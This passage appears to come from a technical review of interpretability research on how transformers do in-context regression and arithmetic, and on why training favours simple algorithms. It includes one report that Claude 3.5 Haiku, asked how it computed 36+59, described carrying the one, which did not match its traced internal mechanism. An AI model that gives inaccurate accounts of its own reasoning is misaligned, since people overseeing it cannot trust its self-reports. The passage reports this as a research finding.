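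Ordinary transformers also use softmax and receive $x$ and $y$ as separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated the tokens, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent. Its first layer apparently copied each $y$ into the preceding token, much as an induction head starts by copying information between neighbouring tokens. The copying needed softmax, but a single softmax layer given combined tokens couldn't match a gradient step.

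### What deeper transformers compute

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared standard transformers with textbook methods. On data without noise, the best match for one-layer networks was one gradient step, though the match was not close. For two to four layers it was ridge regression, and for eight or more it was least squares. On noisy data, large networks matched ridge regression with the optimal $\lambda$.

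They also trained probes on the internal values. The vector version of $\sum x_iy_i$ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, the order expected from several of the candidate algorithms.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied how a transformer's predictions improve from layer to layer. They retrained the final readout for every layer, so that each layer produced a prediction, and compared these predictions with successive steps of known algorithms. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton updates, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

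They also tested inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number $\kappa$ measures this imbalance as the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ (with the inputs now as rows). Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa$, while Newton's iteration needs only about $\log\kappa$. The transformers slowed down very little on such data, as Newton's iteration would.

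This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton updates in $k$ layers plus a constant number of extra layers. The trained networks progressed about three times as fast, so they probably weren't using that construction. Fu and colleagues also mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges as fast as Newton's iteration. Whether the networks use gradient descent or Newton's iteration may therefore partly depend on how we describe the algorithm, as with the clock and the pizza.

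Constructions cannot settle which algorithm transformers learn, because too many of them exist. Transformers can implement least squares, ridge regression and other standard methods, and *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a direct solution with linear attention. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that each algorithm needs particular weights, and that it is unclear whether training can find them. Akyürek and colleagues' construction for ridge regression needs internal vectors whose size grows with the square of the number of inputs, yet their trained networks came close to ridge regression on 16 inputs with vectors of only 32 numbers.

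Matching outputs on typical prompts does not establish that two models use the same algorithm either. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which researchers altered prompts to cause wrong predictions. These attacks transferred poorly from transformers to classical algorithms and between transformers trained from different random seeds. Networks that agree on ordinary prompts can evidently differ on unusual ones, which is evidence against the idea that they all learn exactly the same algorithm.

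For pretrained language models, the evidence conflicts. According to Fu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues concluded from language tasks that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning by gradient descent, while Shen and colleagues argued that real language models don't work this way. The regression experiments can't resolve this disagreement, because language tasks may differ from regression. Translating a word after a few examples, for instance, may mostly require recognizing a familiar task.

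### From memorized tasks to a general method

A model can also solve regression prompts by recognizing a familiar task if training repeats the same hidden rules. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of distinct rules, or tasks, in training (the *task diversity*) while keeping the total number of training prompts fixed.

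With up to about 64 tasks, their transformer closely matched Bayesian averaging over the training tasks and couldn't solve new ones. With many more tasks, it solved new ones too, as ridge regression does. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 tasks. Above it, even after two million training steps, the learning curves looked like those of a network that never saw the same task twice.

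It is surprising that the network generalizes at all here, because memorizing the training tasks and averaging over them gives the lowest expected training loss for any finite number of tasks. A network that uses ridge regression fits its training data slightly worse than it could. Task diversity therefore changes which method the network learns, without changing which method has the lowest expected training loss.

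The diversity of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks come from. With enough diversity of this kind, networks could generalize even to tasks that had zero probability under the training distribution. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies two simplified learners. With more training tasks, both performed better on new tasks, but one became less accurate on the training tasks.

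### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for which strategy a transformer will use. They trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks of three kinds: linear regression, estimating the mix of balls in an urn, and labelling noisy items. Throughout training, they compared the transformers' predictions with those of a memorizing method $M$, which averages over the training tasks, and a generalizing method $G$, which assumes tasks come from the full distribution. For regression, $G$ is ridge regression.

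With a middling number of tasks, the networks first came close to $G$ and later moved towards $M$, the reverse of the usual order in grokking. Wurgaft and colleagues describe this as if the network were weighing two hypotheses. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, its prediction should be $p\,M + (1-p)\,G$, where

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^\beta.$$

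$\Delta L(D)$ is how much lower $M$'s loss is than $G$'s on the training tasks. The complexity term $\Delta K(D)^\beta$ stands for $\log 2\,(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta)$, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two methods. To estimate them, the researchers wrote a program for each method, compressed it together with any data it needs, and counted the bits. $M$ has to store every training task, so $K_M$ grows with $D$, while the code for ridge regression stays the same size.

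Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term favours $G$. The advantage of $M$ in loss then accumulates until it outweighs the difference in complexity. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*(D) = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks delay it because $M$ becomes more complex and because its predictions get closer to those of $G$, which reduces $\Delta L$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time.

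Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are free parameters. The researchers fitted them to 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and held out the rest, repeating this for 72 combinations of task and network settings. For regression, the formula reached an average $R^2$ of 0.97, meaning it accounted for 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. That number somewhat overstates how well the formula works, since $M$ and $G$ often give similar answers. The correlation of 0.99 between $p$ and a separate measure of how close the networks were to $M$ or $G$ is better evidence, and the researchers hadn't used that measure for fitting.

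The formula also fits the effect of network size. Wider MLP layers led to more memorization, and the fitted $\beta$ fell as width increased, so complexity counted for less. But researchers have to train networks of a given width to fit $\beta$ before they can predict what others of that width will do.

The complexity estimate is probably the weakest part, because a program that is short in Python may not be compact in a transformer. In three of the classification settings, the formula failed to predict that networks would memorize a handful of items, and Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the estimated size of the code for $G$ by five. The formula also requires knowing both methods in advance and doesn't cover the very beginning of training. It can predict when a network will behave like ridge regression, but not which algorithm its layers use to do so, such as gradient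 steps or Newton updates.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the diversity threshold, further training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. In the new experiments, networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both ridge regression and $M$, but faster towards $M$. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that such networks would probably memorize eventually, but this is an extrapolation, since the networks were still getting closer to ridge regression when training ended.

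*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports the existence of a real threshold in the number of tasks. In its experiments, the time until memorization grew roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of tasks, so halving the distance to 7,000 quadruples the time. The paper hypothesizes that networks trained on more than 7,000 tasks never switch to memorizing. No experiment of realistic length could distinguish very slow memorization from none.

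The two strategies may help each other as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) used a task that a network can solve from the prompt or from memory. Training ended with a mixture of the two strategies, and in-context learning seems to have appeared along the way partly because they helped each other develop. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can mix the predictions of two strategies, but it has no term for one making the other easier to learn.

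## Ordinary addition in large language models

In 2022, after working out how a small transformer adds modulo 113, Nanda guessed that none of the Fourier structure would carry over to other problems, though he expected some of the broader insights to. Ordinary addition in a language model is a good test of this guess because sums are only a tiny part of the text the model learns from, and ordinary sums don't wrap around like the hours on a clock. The obvious method would be to place numbers along a line and add lengths.

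### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each of these numbers and each answer is a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and took the Fourier transform of the internal values after the first layer. Among the faster waves, those with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, stood out. For numbers below 100, the values also contained a part that grew almost in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two in one formula for the vector $h_a$ at the position of the number $a$:

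$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \dots,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, which they fitted separately for each layer, places these nine quantities in the residual stream. With a single period, the numbers would lie on a helix, which circles around while moving along a line. With four, they lie on what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. They included the period of 100 because that slower wave was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

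To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they patched it into sums with a different first number. For example, they could run 12+59, replace the vector for 12 with the helix's version of 36, and see how much the logit of 95 rises. The average increases, at the best layer for each kind of patch, were:

| What replaces the vector for the first number | Increase in the logit of the new answer |
|---|---|
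| The real vector | 8.34 |
| The helix, with nine terms | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The circles clearly matter more than the line. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any ordering. The helix fitted to the correct order did less well on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where it produced an increase of 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real vector.

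At the position of the equals sign, where the model has to predict the answer, the internal values fit a helix for the sum $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore propose that the models use the clock algorithm, which adds the angles on each circle. In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) copy the two helices to this position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into logits. For 36+59, the angles would be:

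| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is around 95 |

If all four circles counted equally, the clock formula would give 95 a score of 4, its neighbours 94 and 96 a score of 1.12, and 85 and 105 a score of 3.81. The most likely mistake is to be off by 10, because 85 and 105 differ from 95 only on the largest circle. GPT-J's errors follow this pattern. When it answered with a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for signs that the model was failing to carry and found none.

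"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" gives a plausible explanation for why GPT-J doesn't simply add along a line. A straight line fitted the number vectors very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100. Small errors in position are enough to move the result to a neighbouring number, and the small circles in GPT-J's representation of numbers prevent this.

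The evidence is weakest for the step in which the MLPs turn two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how this happens, and only suppose that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities. This gap matters because the pizza algorithm, found in small modular networks, also starts from circles and reaches the correct angle without the clock's multiplication. The helix for the sum was also a poorer fit in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

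### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from the neurons instead and reached a very different conclusion. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using only problems the models already solved.

In Llama3-8B, the circuit consisted of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. It was found by patching in the output of one head or MLP at a time from a run on another problem. With everything else set to its average value, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. In the second half of the network, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough to maintain this performance.

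Next, they plotted each neuron's activity against the two input numbers. For subtraction, one neuron was active when the result lay between 150 and 180, and its output weights raised the logits of numbers in that range. On 226−68, it therefore promotes the correct answer, 158, but it promotes many wrong answers equally. Other neurons responded to inputs in a certain range or to even numbers. A program compared the problems that activated each neuron most with those that fitted a given pattern, and counted a match if the overlap was above 60%. It classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

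In this account, the model gets 36+59 right by combining many weak rules. A rule for sums in the nineties raises the scores of all ten candidates from 90 to 99, and a rule for sums ending in 5 raises the scores of 85, 95 and 105, so only 95 is raised by both.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by removing all neurons of one type. On problems that matched the type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy on the matching problems didn't fall to zero, partly because several types of rule contribute to each answer. Removing neurons from all the types that matched a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from types that didn't match.

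"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorization. In Llama3-8B, the problems the model got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics, on average, than the problems it got right, so a lack of suitable heuristics didn't cause the mistakes. Instead, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

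The heuristics also appeared gradually. In saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training to step 143,000, the neurons that made up the final set of heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance. Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier method that the heuristics replaced, unlike in grokking. But step 23,000 was the first saved version that was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier one.

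### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this very sum, 36+59. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that consists of features, units that are active on few inputs and are usually easier to interpret than neurons. Then they followed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They found two main paths, which run in parallel:

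| | Features for the inputs | Features for the combination | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Near 36, near 57 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | 6 plus 9 | Ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Children learn a different method at school, adding the last digits first to find what to carry. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, so a model's own explanation is apparently poor evidence of the algorithm it used.

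The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of references, it helped Haiku predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. That year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit path causes the answer's last digit, and that the model reuses the same feature in very different contexts.

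### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts largely describe the same computation at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as a heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as following a wave of period 10, and in Anthropic's diagram it would belong to the last-digit path. The sum's rough size can come from slower waves, such as the one with period 100. Anthropic's researchers described their features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the clock method.

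The removal experiments can't distinguish between heuristics and waves either. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5 matters most for those sums, so removing it should do the most damage there, which is also what the heuristics account predicts.

Even the small networks for modular addition would look like bags of heuristics to someone who inspected one neuron at a time, because each first-layer neuron only narrows down the candidates, as McCracken and colleagues showed. We call the whole an algorithm because one formula with a few frequencies describes all of the neurons. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the phrase "the addition circuit" because it suggests one self-contained mechanism, when there are several parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone. That description is fair, but it would also apply to a clock with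 several frequencies.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the models' addition the waves explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. Some of the important features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, which a few waves describe poorly. A bag of heuristics could also contain odd rules that fit no formula, and the 9% of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues couldn't classify may include some.

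### Adding months with the same neurons

The strongest evidence for a common mechanism comes from questions such as "What month is six months after August?" *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama3.1-8B treats August as 8, computes 6+8=14 and then converts 14 to February. It doesn't move around a circle of twelve, as the clock algorithm would, even though language models represent the months on such a circle.

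Feucht and colleagues first searched the residual stream for the directions that carry the month, the number to add and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the month or the number along these directions changed the answer as expected in over 95% of cases. Just after the MLP, patching the month worked far less often, which suggests that this MLP combines the two inputs. They got similar results for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

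They then patched between tasks. Copying the result of 6+8 into a question about months made the model answer "February", and copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made it answer 14. Such swaps succeeded in just over 60% of cases. The model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March, which it couldn't have done if it represented numbers on a circle of twelve.

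The success rate for months includes answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for such small sums. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) fit this explanation because they all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle.

Researchers identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the MLP, that perform the addition for all four tasks. The neurons are grouped by the period of their activity, and each writes to the circle with the same period. In the model where the helix for the sum had fitted worst, these neurons are therefore both rules that respond to particular sums and parts of a Fourier computation.

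But the circles don't seem to control the answer completely. Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times as strong as normal to steer the answer with the circles alone.

### What the accounts leave unexplained

| Account | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Helix for the first number, GPT-J | 86% of the effect of the real vector | 14% |
| Helix formula for single neurons, GPT-J | About 75% of the performance with the neurons' real values | About 25% |
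| Heuristics, Llama3-8B | 96% of performance for the circuit, with patterns for 91% of its selected neurons | 4% of performance, 9% of neurons |
| Traced sum, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not measured for the simplified diagram | Unknown |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which account is best. The impressive 96% figure concerns where the computation happens, not how it works. For single neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the most important 1%. With the rest set to their average values, the model could still complete 80% of the prompts. If the formula keeps three quarters of that performance, it would account for about 60% of the prompts. Both teams restricted their patching experiments to problems the models could solve.

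Anthropic's largest replacement model for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, but that figure measures its error overall, not on sums specifically. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do.

### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

The frequencies a small network learns for modular addition depend largely on chance, but different language models have the same periods. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and several models that aren't transformers. The peaks also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

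A peak in the Fourier transform is weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. It shows that the average embedding of numbers ending in 3, say, differs from the average for numbers ending in 4, but the embeddings within each group can vary so much that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues tested this by using probes to read each number's remainder after division by 10 from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM trained on the same text had a larger peak but scored at chance. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, improved its score.

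Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, drawn so that the overall frequencies stayed the same, preserved the peaks but left the probes performing at chance. Moving numbers into unrelated texts, while keeping their order, reduced the score for remainders modulo 10 from 85 to 29. The usable structure must therefore come from the words and other numbers that surround a number.

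Training on sums alone can produce the same structure, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. With nine-digit numbers, each token holds three digits, so each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. All the networks trained on these numbers learned clear circles for 2, 5 and 10. With three-digit numbers, the whole sum fits into one token, so nothing wraps around. These networks learned different representations depending on the random seed and the training method. With one method, one run generalized and the other never did.

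In base 15, the networks learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 the peaks appeared at arbitrary places. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, while 16 is a power of 2. This resembles the exact version of the theorem that McCracken and colleagues had expected to find in their networks.

These results are good evidence that the shared periods come from the way people write numbers, and that the architecture and training method determine whether a model can use them. For periods 2, 5 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The probe results show how large models represent numbers, but not how they add them.

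### How Nanda's guess turned out

Nanda's guess was wrong if taken literally. Language models use waves to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and the interventions show that these waves are not just a side effect of number frequencies. Nanda made the guess in a list of small algorithmic problems, and it also fails for such problems, since networks that compose permutations learn components of the group's Fourier transform.

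However, mainly the representation has carried over to language models. Nobody has yet isolated the trigonometric identities in one, so the clock remains a hypothesis there. Ordinary addition is also closely related to modular addition, because finding the last digit of a sum means adding modulo 10. The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted for tasks without such modular structure, such as copying a list or finding the most frequent symbol, contain no waves.

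## Why training prefers some algorithms

Language models share periods of 2, 5 and 10 partly because of how people write numbers. But training data alone can never explain why a network learns one algorithm rather than another, because an enormous number of functions fit any finite set of examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return one in the same range. Suppose such a function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions, about 288 quintillion, that agree with these examples. Most people would guess that the function returns 0 for 0, but only one in nineteen of the matching functions does. One that doesn't is $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ modulo 19, which returns 9.

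A learner that considered all functions equally likely would do no better than chance on new inputs. This is a version of the *No Free Lunch theorem*. Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove this limit, because those problems don't determine which lessons apply to the next one. So a network that generalizes must favor some functions over others before it sees any data. Researchers have looked for the source of this preference in the number of weight settings that compute each function, the penalty on large weights, the shape of the loss around its lowest points, and a general tendency to find short programs.

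### Most random weights compute simple functions

*Simplicity bias* is a preference for simple functions over complex ones that fit the same data. It could exist before training begins if more settings of the weights compute simple functions than complex ones.

A single neuron already shows this. Let it have two inputs $a$ and $b$, each 1 or −1, and answer "yes" when $w_1a + w_2b + c$ is positive. If we draw the two weights and the constant independently from the same bell curve around zero, the 16 possible functions have very unequal chances:

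| Functions | How many | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes, always no, copy one input, or reverse one input | 6 | 10.8% |
| AND, OR and others that treat one of the four input pairs differently | 8 | 4.4% |
| XOR and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

The neuron copies or reverses $a$ whenever $|w_1|$ is larger than $|w_2| + |c|$, which happens quite often by chance. Computing AND requires a closer balance between the three numbers.

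In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis did this with a larger network, which had seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. There are $2^{128}$ yes-or-no functions of seven bits. If they were all equally likely, even ten billion random weight settings would almost certainly produce no function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and those had regular output tables that a compression program could shorten a lot. An upper bound from information theory has the same form:

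$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\,K(f)+b},$$

where $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights compute $f$, $K(f)$ is the complexity of $f$ in bits, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$.

Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, asked whether this bias is the right strength for learning. The number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If the probability of each function also halves, every level of complexity has about the same total probability, and the level that is favored depends on the data. Mingard and colleagues predicted quite accurately which functions trained networks would learn by combining each function's probability under random weights with how well it fitted the training data. They also weakened the bias in one type of network by using larger random weights, which made the network magnify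 small differences between its inputs. Those networks generalized worse, even when the target was simple. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the experiment changed the bias without changing the learning task.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that suggests where the bias comes from. In wide networks, a disproportionately large share of weight settings computes functions that a much narrower network could compute. A simple function doesn't need many of the neurons, and many different weight settings keep those neurons from affecting the output.

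Gradient descent may add little simplicity bias of its own. In small experiments, researchers drew random weights until a network fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalized well too. Mingard and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent mostly reaches the same functions as random sampling, with similar frequencies.

But gradient descent does impose an order on what a network learns. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the clearest case, a network with several layers and no activation functions, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly. With two layers and suitable starting weights, such a network learns each pattern in the data separately. If a pattern has strength $s$ in the data, the strength $a$ that the network has learned grows as

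$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. With $\tau=1$ and a starting value of 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5, and a pattern of strength 0.5 at time 6.2. If training stops in between, the network has learned only the stronger pattern. A count of weight settings has no term for time, so it cannot predict this. It also fits badly with the steady hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found in sparse parity.

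A more basic objection is that sampling experiments count functions, and many algorithms can compute the same function. The clock and pizza algorithms both return the right answer for every pair of numbers, so a sampling experiment would add their probabilities together. Such an experiment can help explain why a network learns true addition rather than an irregular table that fits the same training pairs, but it can't explain how the network adds.

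### Large logits from small weights

Weight decay penalizes the weights themselves, so it can favor one algorithm over another. Vikrant Varma and colleagues used it to explain grokking in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. As in margin maximization, larger logits keep reducing the loss even after the network gets every training example right, and an efficient circuit produces them with a smaller weight penalty.

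The account depends on three conditions: the network can either memorize or use a general method, the general method is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Memorization takes up more room in the weights with every added example, while a general method takes up the same amount however many examples there are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general method needs weights whose squares add up to 100 to put every right answer 10 ahead of the wrong ones. To get the same lead, memorization needs a sum of squares of 0.1 for each training example.

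| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 100 |

With 3,000 examples, the network memorizes first because that is quicker, and its penalty reaches 300. If each circuit's contribution grows in proportion to its squared weights, the network can then shift gradually from memorization to the other circuit. When each circuit provides half of the lead, the total penalty is 150 plus 50, or 200. The lead stays at 10 throughout, so the training loss doesn't change, but the total penalty falls from 300 to 100. With 500 examples, the same pressure favours memorization.

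So there should be a critical training set size. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on a set below this size. It did, and its test accuracy collapsed. They called this ungrokking. Few explanations of grokking have predicted a new phenomenon before anyone had seen it. Near the critical size, some networks reached only partial test accuracy, which the account also predicts. The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, since it multiplies the penalties on memorizing and generalizing by the same factor, and the experiments were consistent with this.

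Still, weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because in 2023 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in a two-layer network without any penalty on the weights. Also, the circuit-efficiency experiments compare a general method with memorization, but the more interesting choice is often between two general methods.

In principle, efficiency could determine that choice too. For XOR, the counting network has a penalty of 10 and the difference network has a penalty of 6. These penalties can change without changing what the networks compute, because doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and constant while halving its output weight leaves its contribution to the output the same. Weight decay will find the balance with the lowest penalty, which is about 9.8 for the counting network and 5.7 for the difference network, so it should still favor the difference network. Making this comparison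 for larger networks requires finding the lowest-penalty version of every competing algorithm. Margin maximization does this for one simplified network that adds modulo $p$, which is why it can predict neurons with a single frequency.

### The volume around a solution

*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, looks at how much room there is around each solution. Levine gives an introduction to it. Let $K(w)$ measure how far the predictions of a network with weights $w$ are from the truth, with $K=0$ for a perfect fit. Let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the share of weight settings for which $K$ is at most $\varepsilon$. (A prior, which states how plausible each setting is before any data, may make some settings count for more.) As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this share behaves like

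$$v(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. A smaller $\lambda$ means that more settings are nearly perfect. The whole number $m$ affects only the logarithm, and $c$ is a constant.

In the ordinary case, the loss around the best solution is a bowl and $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are usually *singular*, meaning that some changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, so the bottom of the bowl stretches into a valley. Levine compares $w^2$, a bowl with one weight, with $a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The table adds the two-weight bowl $a^2+b^2$, with every weight between −1 and 1:

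| Loss at most | $w^2$ | $a^2+b^2$ | $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.000079% | 0.79% |
| Learning coefficient | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Adding a second weight to the bowl makes good settings much rarer. The function $a^2b^2$ also has two weights, but it has the same learning coefficient as a one-weight bowl.

To see what this means for a choice between solutions, we can put a bowl and a valley into the same loss:

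$$K(a,b) = b^2\left(a^2+(b-1)^2\right).$$

This is zero at the single point $a=0$, $b=1$ and everywhere on the line $b=0$. Both fit perfectly, but the point has a local learning coefficient of 1 and the line has 1/2.

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all settings of the weights instead of picking one. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of a setting is roughly proportional to $e^{-nK}$. If both weights lie between −2 and 2, the region around the line gets about $1.6\sqrt n$ times as much probability as the region around the point, which is 94% of the total after 100 examples and 99.4% after 10,000. More data strengthens this preference even though both solutions fit the data equally well, because nearly right settings lose probability as $n$ grows, and far more of the settings that are almost exactly right lie near the line.

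Watanabe proved this in general. He also proved that such a learner's expected error on new data is about $\lambda/n$, so in the Bayesian setting the solutions with the most weight also generalize best.

If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without affecting the function. A compact algorithm needs few neurons, so it leaves many directions in weight space flat, which lowers $\lambda$.

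One objection is that networks learn by gradient descent, not by averaging over all possible weights. If we start the example at $a=0.1$, $b=1.1$ and follow the slope in small steps, we end up at the point and stay there, although nearly all of the posterior lies elsewhere. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, so volume doesn't affect the result as it would for a process that visits the whole space.

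Gradient descent and Bayesian inference may be closer in practice. Levine mentions work by Khan and Rue that derives gradient descent on random batches of data, along with other training methods, as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. Adding the right amount of random noise to gradient descent makes it sample from the posterior, and researchers use this to estimate the learning coefficient around a trained network's weights. The estimate jumps at certain points during training, apparently when new internal structure forms. So far this evidence comes mostly from relatively small networks, and it shows that the coefficient changes as training progresses but doesn't establish that it influences the course of training.

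### Whether simple geometry means a readable algorithm

Levine's paper, which invites mathematicians to work on AI safety, includes a problem that tests this theory on modular addition. Problem MAIS-06 takes an odd modulus $p$ and a network with one hidden layer of $H \ge 2p-1$ neurons:

$$f_w(a,b) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} V_j\left(u'_j(a)+u''_j(b)\right)^2.$$

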